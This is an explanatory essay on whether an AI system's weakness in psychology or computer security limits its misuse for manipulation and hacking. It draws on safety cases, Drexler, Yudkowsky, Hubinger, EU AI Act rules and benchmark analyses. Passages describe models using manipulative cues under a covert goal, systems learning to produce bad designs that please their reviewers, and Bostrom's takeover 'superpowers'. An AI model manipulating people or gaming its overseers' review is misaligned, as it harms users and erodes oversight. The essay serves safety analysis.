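# Does narrow competence limit AI misuse in manipulation and cyberattacks?

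## What it means for a missing skill to limit misuse

The competence limit is the claim that an AI system's weakness in a field reliably limits the harm it can do through that field. On this view, a system weak in human psychology cannot manipulate people, and one weak in computer security cannot break into computers. Several safety proposals depend on this claim. A developer might keep a system narrow, leave a subject out of its training, or remove the subject from the finished model, expecting that people will then be unable to misuse the system in that field.

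Suppose a company trains a model to write good software and keeps every exercise in attacking software out of the training. The model can still read a program, work out what each line does and correct mistakes. An attacker could exploit some of those mistakes, and a model that can repair them may also be able to exploit them.

A chatbot that does badly on every test of how people think and feel could still change many minds if it talks to millions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT at 700 million. If a chatbot with that audience changed the mind of one user in 10,000 each week, it would change 70,000 minds a week.

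### Terms

A narrow system performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, learns from broad data and can attempt tasks in many fields. The border between the two is blurry. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. A narrow system can still be very good at the one task an attacker needs, such as searching software for faults.

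Domain competence is how well a system performs the tasks of one field, and it usually varies within that field. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, one AI system placed in the top 3% of a security competition for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Whether that system was "weak in security" depends on which competition is used to judge it.

Transfer is a gain in one domain that comes from training or ability in another. If learning to write software also makes a model better at finding faults in software, skill has transferred from programming to security. A developer who left security out of the training may then still end up with a model that has some security skill.

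Persuasion is communication that changes what a person believes or does. Manipulation is one kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, March 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers evidence and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. This definition includes deception as a special case but excludes coercion, which restricts a person's options by force.

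The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, instead defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without that person's full awareness or understanding. A message that openly tries to frighten people into a decision may count as manipulation under DeepMind's definition but not under the report's, since readers can see the message's purpose. DeepMind's definition is more useful for this subject because it concerns how the influence works. Its weak point is the word "deliberately". A recommender, the kind of program that chooses which posts or videos people see, may contain no representation of anyone's reasoning. Read strictly, "deliberately" would exclude recommenders by definition, but whether they can manipulate people should be decided by evidence.

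In computer security, a vulnerability is a fault in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the fault to gain unauthorised access or control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept, which falls between the two, shows only that someone can reproduce or reach the fault, not that an attacker could cause harm with it. Every model they tested could trigger the faults, but few could build working exploits.

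Propensity is how often a system attempts a harmful behaviour, and efficacy is how often the attempt succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues measure them separately because the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict its success in their experiments. The competence limit is a claim about efficacy, so it holds even for a system that constantly attempts harm, as long as every attempt fails.

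Uplift is how much more a person can do with a system than without it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) measures it by tiers of attacker. In its example, a system gives uplift if it lets a technical non-expert find or use vulnerabilities as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides uplift by whether an attacker succeeds more often (efficacy uplift), launches more attacks (volume uplift), or goes after larger and better-defended victims (target uplift). Tiers of skill capture efficacy uplift much better than volume uplift, and Goemans and colleagues call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

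### Misuse, and harm that nobody asked for

Misuse means that a person uses a system to cause harm on purpose, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write to victims or a criminal group has a model search for a way into a company. The debate about the competence limit is mainly about misuse, but a system can also do harm without being asked to. Bengio and colleagues report that products optimised to keep users engaged, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence although nobody set out to harm the users. In the DeepMind experiments, a model with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate still used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies.

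A missing skill may limit harm more when nobody is directing the system than when a person is misusing it. A person who misuses a system brings intentions, and may also bring knowledge, money and other software to make up for what the system lacks. A system that nobody is directing has only its own abilities and whatever tools it can reach. But unintended harm may not require much skill. For example, an engagement-driven product can keep people attached because its developers rewarded whatever held their attention.

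### Four conditions

The competence limit is related to a formal argument that safety researchers call an inability argument, which holds that a system could not cause the harm even without any safeguards. Researchers use inability arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives a standard form, in which a red team (testers who act as attackers) identifies ways to cause harm and designs test tasks that the system would have to master first. The system must fail those tasks even after being trained to do them, and must keep failing as it learns or as people modify it.

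The argument for a competence limit is that an AI system can't be used to cause a particular harm because it lacks a particular skill. This argument holds only if the harm requires that skill, the system actually lacks it and will continue to lack it, and nobody else can supply it.

A skill that seems necessary for misuse often isn't. Murray and colleagues considered whether failing at each of the 14 types of step in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, would ruin a given attack. Their model of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) leaves out "persistence", the ability to keep access to a computer through restarts and password changes. Attackers often use persistence, but a fast attacker can finish without it, so using an AI that is very bad at it would not stop the attack. For manipulation, the similar question is whether changing a person's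 mind requires theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by what they believe and want. The section "Whether persuading people requires understanding them" examines this question.

A low test score does not prove that a system lacks a skill. Goemans and colleagues list ways in which a test can understate what a system can do. The tasks may not resemble real attacks, and evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the system does badly. Evaluators may also fail to draw out the system's full ability, because better prompts, added software tools and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected dataset) can raise performance dramatically. Most tests also examine one skill at a time. A cyber range, which is a simulated network where testers can run a whole attack, comes closer to real conditions. "How well models hack when security tasks are left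 out of their training" looks at whether leaving a skill out of training produces a system that lacks it.

To limit misuse, the skill must also stay missing. Developers have two main ways to make a model lack a skill. Data filtering removes material on a subject from the training data before training begins, and unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses the knowledge or skill. Someone might undo either by fine-tuning the model on the missing subject. This is a particular worry for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The section "Whether a skill can be removed from a model and kept out" covers attempts to do this.

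Finally, the attacker must be unable to get the missing skill elsewhere, which depends on the attacker as much as on the system. A second AI system or a human specialist could supply it. Murray and colleagues note that criminal groups can also buy an exploit, for an estimated $10,000 to $50,000, or use free collections of exploits. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may hold a private database of vulnerabilities and use it to train a model better than any outside evaluator could. "The view that attackers and defences matter more than the model's own skills" discusses this condition further.

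The inference fails if any one of these conditions fails. A condition can also fail partly, because a skill may be useful but not essential, or the model may be weak at it rather than lack it entirely. Some arithmetic shows how much a partial failure weakens the inference.

### An attack in five steps

Take an attack of five steps that succeeds only if every step does. The overall chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. Murray and colleagues build their models in this way, and call it a first approximation, because it ignores partial success. Let four steps succeed with probability 0.9 each, and let the fifth, which needs the missing skill, succeed with probability 0.05. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

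0.05 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.033, or 3.3%

With the skill, and a probability of 0.9 at each of the five steps, the attacker's chance of success would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The missing skill therefore cuts that chance by a factor of 18. This is the competence limit at its most effective, and the calculation is correct given its assumptions.

Suppose, however, that a second route avoids the missing skill and succeeds with probability 0.4 at that step. An attacker who takes it has an overall chance of success of 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 26%. If the attacker can try both routes in the same attack, and they fail independently, the chance rises to 28%. Such alternatives are common. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security company Sophos on ransomware incidents at companies with 100 to 250 employees. The root cause was an exploited vulnerability in 29% of incidents and compromised credentials, such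 as stolen passwords, in 30%. An attacker whose model can't write exploits could still try to get in with stolen credentials.

If the original route still succeeds 3.3% of the time but the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − 0.033)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 96%, and the expected number of successes is 3.3.

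Making each attempt less likely to succeed does not limit total harm, because attackers can make more attempts. Murray and colleagues calculate the harm from a type of attack from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. A missing skill lowers only the chance of success. For a ransomware group of about ten people working without useful help from AI, they estimate about 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range from 75 to 500, and a success rate of about 10%, or roughly 20 successes. If the success rate were 3.3%, the same group would still have six or seven successes, and it could get back to 20 by tripling its attempts. An AI system that makes attempts easier could therefore cancel out the protection that its missing skill provides.

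A missing skill limits misuse more when an attacker has few attempts. Cheng and colleagues observe that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit. A 3.3% success rate per attempt then leaves the attacker with a 3.3% chance overall, because they can't retry.

The 96% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, which favors the attacker. Attempts on the same target tend to fail for the same reason. If the weak step always works against one target in 20 and never works against the other 19, the average chance at that step is still 0.05, and one attempt on a randomly chosen target still succeeds 3.3% of the time. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on that target succeeds is only about 5%, because repeated attempts don't help against the 19 targets where the weak step never works.

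The general formula, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives for language models making repeated tries at a set of problems, is

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, which differs from problem to problem, and E is the average over problems. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, its average is never lower than its value at the average p. Using the average rate, as the 96% does, therefore overstates the attacker's chances whenever targets differ in difficulty.

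The overstatement can be large. If a model has some chance of solving a problem, its probability of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average of this probability over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, if enough of them are very hard. In the paper's data on repeated attempts to draw harmful answers from leading AI systems with 159 test prompts, the success rates had the long tail of hard cases that produces this slower decline. The pattern is common but not universal, since one smaller model, Llama 3 8B, lacked that tail and did not follow the power law.

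A single organisation that happens to be a hard target may stay safe through any number of attempts. But an attacker who does not care which victim pays can move to a new target after each failure. The outcomes of 100 attempts on 100 different targets are close to independent, unless the same obstacle protects all of them.

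## The view that a system cannot do harm with a skill it lacks

Software that excels at one task often has no ability at another. A chess engine that beats every human player can't write a sentence. On this view, developers could therefore deliberately build systems that are superb at engineering but useless for deceiving anyone.

The view is appealing partly because such a system would not have to be trustworthy. *Safety Cases* sorts arguments for the safety of AI systems into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference (relying on the judgement of AI advisers). Only inability arguments do not depend on safeguards or on AI systems behaving well.

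### Designs that leave people out

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "behaviorist genie" on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, for a kind of AI that carries out the tasks people give it. It would understand materials and machines very well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, as Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests. But it would model minds only in ways its designers had approved beforehand. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which studied behavior without discussing what goes on inside the head.

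The restriction is meant to prevent manipulation by denying the system a detailed understanding of the people it might manipulate. To trick its programmers, a system would have to work out what they believe, what they would notice and how they would react to a particular message. A system with only a crude picture of them could not plan in that detail.

Yudkowsky outlined two ways to build a system that avoids modeling people in detail. The system could detect whenever a problem was becoming one about minds and switch to an approved, simpler model. Or developers could use only algorithms that they understand and that do not improve themselves, and shape them to have little ability to model people. The first approach must reliably detect whenever the system models a person, including when it models things that people partly affect, such as prices, traffic and the files on a computer. The second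 could need constant human supervision. Yudkowsky imagined a system that asks once per second for permission to model some new human subject.

He conceded that the restriction would leave most of the other problems of building a safe genie unsolved, and that it might be impossible to find a set of permitted models that is useful without being dangerous. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, was more doubtful. He wrote in a comment on Arbital that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also argued that if a system becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. That second criticism is strong against a plan for containing a hostile AI. It matters less for misuse, where the hostility comes from the user, because a system that understood people only crudely would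 still give a fraudster less help.

Evan Hubinger included a similar idea, "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools to inspect the model's internal computations and check that they concern only such problems. Hubinger expected a model that had never learned how people think to be much less able to trick them, though he did not claim that it would be unable to.

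The proposal offers much less protection against hacking. Software is a subject in engineering, and some attacks depend only on how a program works, without any need to fool people. To extend the protection to hacking, developers would have to leave out software, which would remove much of the model's value.

Hubinger conceded several weaknesses. The most capable STEM models might still develop aims that conflict with people's. A model that considers only permitted problems could build a second model that considers others, so inspecting the first would not be enough. A STEM model also could not help researchers align other AI systems with human aims, because that work requires thinking about people. It might speed up the development of advanced AI without making it safer.

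Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give another reason to keep a system ignorant of people: its work is easier to check. They imagine engineers reviewing an AI system's designs for a city's public transport. If the system knows about transport but nothing about the engineers, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If the system has also learned what engineers like, it may produce bad designs that look good.

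Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of the designs a system might produce are good, and that the engineers approve all of those plus 5% of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

Now suppose the system has learned how to please the engineers, and half of its bad designs get through. The share falls to

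0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 18%

The engineers' approval has become much weaker evidence, although they apply the same standards as before. The system's ignorance does not entirely remove this problem, because engineers who keep rebuilding a system until they like its designs are selecting for designs that please them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when somebody rejects a design and starts again.

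They apply the same reasoning to hacking and manipulation. Both are much easier for a system that can predict people's mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook. They think a small design change, possibly just a bug, could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them.

### Specialisation without deliberate ignorance

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can get highly capable AI without building a single system that can do everything. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a task such as translating text, designing aircraft or proving theorems. His list of services that developers could build as largely separate systems includes both computer hacking and computer security.

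One of Drexler's reasons is that abilities irrelevant to a system's task still use computing power, so developers who optimise for the task and for efficiency will tend to remove them. He compares this with vehicles, since a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. Developers could even treat computing power as more expensive than it is to remove unwanted abilities.

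Drexler's other reason is that information missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs. A system can infer some things that nobody told it, but only within limits. His example is that no system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The limit also applies to groups of systems, since one component cannot pass on information it does not have.

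Drexler doubted that anyone would gain much by training one system to do very different things, such as driving a car and making witty conversation. In 2019 researchers still found it hard to transfer learning even between similar video games. But his report also describes a Google translation model that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than a model for one pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. A single general-purpose model can now converse, translate and write programs. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, written after large language models had arrived, Drexler still presented general intelligence as something that a flexible system of services can have. That may be a good way to organise AI, but his cost argument is now much weaker as a prediction, because developers were willing to fund abilities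 that any single task does not need.

Drexler thought a system could know a great deal and still be safe, mainly because its task was narrow. A translation system, for example, would work better if it knew a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, and he considered it safe because it would use that knowledge only to translate.

He also conceded that narrow tasks can be harmful in themselves. Bad actors could use AI services, and companies already used AI to make games more addictive and to choose messages for their appeal, regardless of their truth. He mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with users and making conversations as long as possible. Specialisation does not protect people from a system like that, which can absorb their attention by doing what its developers trained it to do.

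### Whether a system ignorant of people can serve them

A transport planner will probably plan badly if it doesn't know where people want to go or how much they hate waiting. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this objection to their own proposal. They add that even when a system does a purely abstract task, such as proving theorems, it is unclear how anyone would use the results to make the world better. Keeping knowledge of people out of a system may also be difficult, because even a set of puzzles contains some information about the people who wrote it.

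One reply is to choose tasks that need little knowledge of people. Hubinger's examples are protein folding and nanotechnology, which could bring enormous economic benefits and help cure major illnesses. For tasks that involve people, crude knowledge might be enough. A system that plans transport could use passenger counts for each hour and station without representing what any passenger believes, and a behaviorist genie's designers could put such counts on the approved list. This is a good answer for the transport planner, but it means the system knows something about people. The section "The view that a narrow system can manipulate or hack without understanding its target" discusses whether crude knowledge can be enough for manipulation.

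Another reply, based on Drexler's approach, is to put the knowledge of people in a separate component. One system would draw up plans and another would predict whether people would approve of them, so the planner could work without that knowledge. But the second system would still contain a detailed model of what people approve of, and Drexler acknowledged that bad actors could misuse such a model too.

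Keeping a system ignorant of people can make it less safe as well as less useful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point to Garrabrant in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). When people supervise how a system thinks, it is likely to learn about them in order to satisfy them, so developers who want to prevent this have to give up a form of supervision that might make the system much safer. Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. The makers of today's chatbots have in effect chosen to model people, since they train their systems on human writing and on people's judgements of the answers.

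### Generality as the thing to regulate

The physicist Anthony Aguirre applies the same intuition to policy in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he proposes restricting general systems and leaving narrow ones comparatively free. He argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He says nobody should build systems with high levels of all three until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. In the meantime, he argues, people could get most of the benefits of AI from "Tool AI", which lacks the full combination.

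Aguirre mainly fears that people will lose control to AI systems that replace them. The triple test makes sense for that danger, because a system that can't act alone or work outside its field would struggle to take control of anything. Misuse is different, because the attacker can supply two of the three properties. A program that is very good at finding software faults and does nothing else has little generality and perhaps no autonomy, but a criminal can decide where to use it and what to do with the results.

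Some obligations in the European Union's AI Act apply only to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as having "significant generality" and being able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently (quoted in Open Future, 2025). Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models.

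The definition sets no threshold for significant generality, but the European Commission offered a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

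A model can also exceed the European Commission's computation threshold for general-purpose AI without counting as a general-purpose model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the Commission's example of a model that exceeds the threshold and generates text, but is competent only at transcribing speech. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather modelling as another task likely to fall outside the definition, and says the guidelines' vague wording leaves companies uncertain.

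Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the lower threshold. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. This is a legal version of the inability argument, but it concerns the model's overall capabilities, so showing that one skill is missing would not be enough.

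The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. A narrow program that found software faults better than any human expert would therefore be exempt by definition from the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties, whatever damage an attacker could do with it. Other parts of the Act, such as its ban on certain manipulative practices, do apply to narrow systems. Breadth is an easy way for regulators to decide which models to examine first, but a lack of breadth is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

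The rules also give little protection against someone adding a missing skill later. A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a company could fine-tune it extensively without taking on a provider's duties.

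### Testing the argument on real kinds of system

The reasoning behind these designs and policies has four steps:

1. A particular harm requires a particular task, such as writing a convincing letter.
2. A system can perform a task only if its training, inputs and outputs provide what the task needs.
3. This system's training, inputs and outputs do not provide it.
4. The system therefore cannot perform the task, and nobody can use it to cause the harm.

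The argument clearly works for some systems. A phishing letter tricks its reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file, and a program that predicts protein structures, such as AlphaFold 3, cannot write one. Yet Bengio and colleagues consider AlphaFold 3 adaptable enough to count as general-purpose. The form of a system's inputs and outputs matters more here than how narrow the system is, as a comparison of four kinds of system shows.

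| System | Input | Output | Training data | Can it write a phishing letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Sequences of molecular building blocks | Positions of atoms | Known sequences and structures | No |
| Speech transcriber | Recorded speech | The words spoken | Speech with transcripts | Only if someone dictates it |
| Translator | Text in one language | The same text in another | Matching sentences in different languages | Only if someone writes it first |
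| Large language model | Almost any text | Almost any text | Broad human writing, often including programs | Yes, unless its training or a safeguard prevents it |

The protein predictor is safe in this respect because it cannot output a letter. An attacker can't get round that with clever instructions, since the predictor doesn't take instructions. Chess engines and weather models have the same protection because their developers built them to output only moves or measurements.

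The translator shows a gap in the fourth step. It may be unable to invent a deception, but a fraudster can use it to translate a deceptive letter for victims who read another language. The fraudster supplies the deception, and the system contributes to the harm by translating it.

The third step is also doubtful for a large language model. Its output can be a letter, a program or a plan, so the format rules out very little. Its training data also makes it hard to keep the model ignorant of people. Drexler quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "almost everything ever written down is about people doing things", with other people having opinions about it. Russell was arguing that AI systems could learn human values by reading, but the same reading would teach them what people want, fear and believe. Leaving out psychology textbooks would remove the theory but keep millions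 of examples in novels, news reports and advice columns.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds, which seem much less likely than human text and video to teach a system about people. A system trained this way could come closer to knowing as little about people as the protein predictor does. It would also have no obvious way to learn a human language, so it could not replace a general-purpose language model for most uses.

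Computer security looks easier to separate from other writing, because much of the specialist knowledge is in identifiable manuals, exercises and reports. A developer can leave such material out of training, as Anthropic chose to do with cyber training, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards. But Drexler's principle requires the information to be missing in use as well as in training, and an attacker can give the model a program's code and a manual on attacking software. An undiscovered fault was never in the training data, so a model that finds one does so by reasoning about the code it is given.

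## The view that general ability supplies the missing skill

People who doubt that narrow competence limits misuse argue that hacking and manipulation consist mostly of skills that honest work also requires, so a model with enough general ability will be fairly good at both even if its developer trained it in neither. They generalise from cases in which a model finds an undiscovered fault by reasoning about code, which it may have learned to do from ordinary programming.

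### Ordinary skills that also serve an attacker

Programmers need to track a program's state, meaning what each variable holds as the program runs, to find out why a total comes out wrong. An attacker uses the same skill to find an input that the program will mishandle. Debugging carries over too, because a first attempt at an exploit often fails and the attacker has to work out why. A long attack also takes planning and sustained effort.

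Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in long attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a cyber range in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated corporate network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If every step had the same chance of success and allowed no second try, those results would correspond to success rates per step of 98.4% and 96.3%:

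0.984³² ≈ 0.60 and 0.963³² ≈ 0.30

If a model's success rate at each step rose by about two percentage points, its chance of completing the attack would double, even if it learned nothing new about security. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can often retry a failed step and AISI's simulated networks had no active defences.

The shared skills probably take a model further in some parts of hacking than in others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concluded that models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. The big advance was in building exploits, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Finding a fault is close to ordinary code review, while building an exploit takes more specialised technique, so if the argument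 is right, models should get good at them in roughly this order. This is weak evidence, though, because the earlier models may also have had security training.

Ordinary conversation and influence also draw on many of the same skills. A good tutor keeps track of what a pupil has said, works out what they have misunderstood, picks examples they will recognise and answers objections before they come up. A fraudster needs the same abilities to keep a victim talking. A developer could not remove these abilities from a chatbot without making it much less useful.

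A model can have most of the components of a skill and still lack the skill. For example, it could read code and plan well but know nothing about how a particular operating system protects its memory. The argument therefore works only if the missing part is small or easy to get. This is often plausible for cyberattacks, since an attacker can supply a manual, but for manipulation it may be hard to say what is missing.

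### Cognitive superpowers and ceilings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a bolder version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "cognitive superpowers" for the abilities he thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, these include intelligence amplification (making itself more intelligent), strategising, social manipulation, hacking and technology research.

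Bostrom argued that an AI with one of these skills could use it to get others. An AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. One that was very good at hacking could steal money and computers to use for more research. If he is right, a test showing that an AI was hopeless at dealing with people would describe only its current ability.

Bostrom was writing about an AI that acts independently, has time to improve itself and is already extraordinary at something. A model that only translates, or one that cannot change its own parameters, does not fit that description. In cases of misuse, however, the user can acquire the missing skill instead. A model that is good at machine learning but cannot manipulate people could still help a criminal fine-tune a second model for fraud.

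One objection is that some abilities have a ceiling, so extra intelligence stops helping. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful ten-year-old, because the game is too easy. Predicting people may have a ceiling for the opposite reason, that it is too hard. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after

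t = d × log₂(E / e)

If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions about a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Weather forecasts run into this problem after about ten days. If human brains amplify tiny differences in a similar way, no system, however intelligent, could reliably predict exactly what a particular person will say next month. It is an open question whether brains do this to an important extent.

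The ceiling on predicting a person's behavior is a good reason to doubt that any AI could control someone precisely over a long period, but a much weaker reason to expect protection from misuse. Human manipulators face the same ceiling and still succeed often enough to make a living. A fraudster who gets a reply every few minutes can adjust the next message without a long forecast, and someone who writes to a million people only needs to know what works on average.

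### Estimating one ability from many tests

If general ability supplies particular skills, models that are good at one thing should tend to be good at others. Researchers can check this because developers and outside testers run models on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. But few models have taken all the same tests, which makes checking harder.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

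expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some models had scores on more than one benchmark, which let the researchers compare models that had no benchmark in common. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero.

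On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has an ability of 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

Although the formula is simple, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

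The formula is based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model, so researchers need another method to test that assumption. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would capture much of the variation.

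The first component usually accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 openly available models and found that the first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and the top three together captured about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third emphasised mainly programming. Those models are now old, but later work has found similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component accounted for 79.4% among 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks.

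Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, about half the variation, for a broader collection of benchmarks from 2023 onwards. It also describes a second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on this component are relatively good at tasks such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and relatively bad at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same pattern using separate indexes for software and mathematics, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

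The general component may be shrinking. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculated that on four benchmarks it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specially for reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

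A single number also misses some of the structure in models' scores. When Zhu used linear methods to predict scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis, several factors gave slightly better predictions than one, but one factor did better when he used methods based on decision trees.

None of this is strong direct evidence about hacking or manipulation. The twelve benchmarks that carry most of the weight in Epoch AI's first component cover subjects such as science, mathematics, programming and games, and none of them measures persuasion. The general index also contains almost no security benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a cyber version, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low and still be very capable in its own field, so a low general score does not show that a narrow system is harmless.

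### Why correlation does not establish transfer

Benchmark scores could rise together in either of two cases, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability drives every skill, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves all the skills at once. In the contingent world, each skill takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models with many skills. The scores look about the same in both worlds.

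A small calculation shows how strong the correlation can be without any transfer. Suppose a model's skill in programming is x + u and its skill in security is x + v. The quantity x is the developer's overall effort, which goes into both fields, while u and v are independent differences in how well the work in each field turned out. If u and v vary equally, then

correlation = Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

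If effort has three times the variance of the field-specific part, the correlation is 0.75, close to the median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of real benchmarks. But in this invented example, training in programming never improves security skill, so a developer who put no effort into security would get no security skill.

Much of the real correlation comes from overall effort and progress. Newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations whatever the cause. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When he removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share of the variation common to all the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Kearns found that the dominant factor in an older set of open models appeared to be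 a proxy for their size (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

A general factor remains after these corrections, but its cause is still ambiguous, because two models released on the same day can differ in how much effort their developers put into every skill. Claude's profile is slight evidence that skills rise together because developers choose to work on all of them. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics until, perhaps, the company worked on that too.

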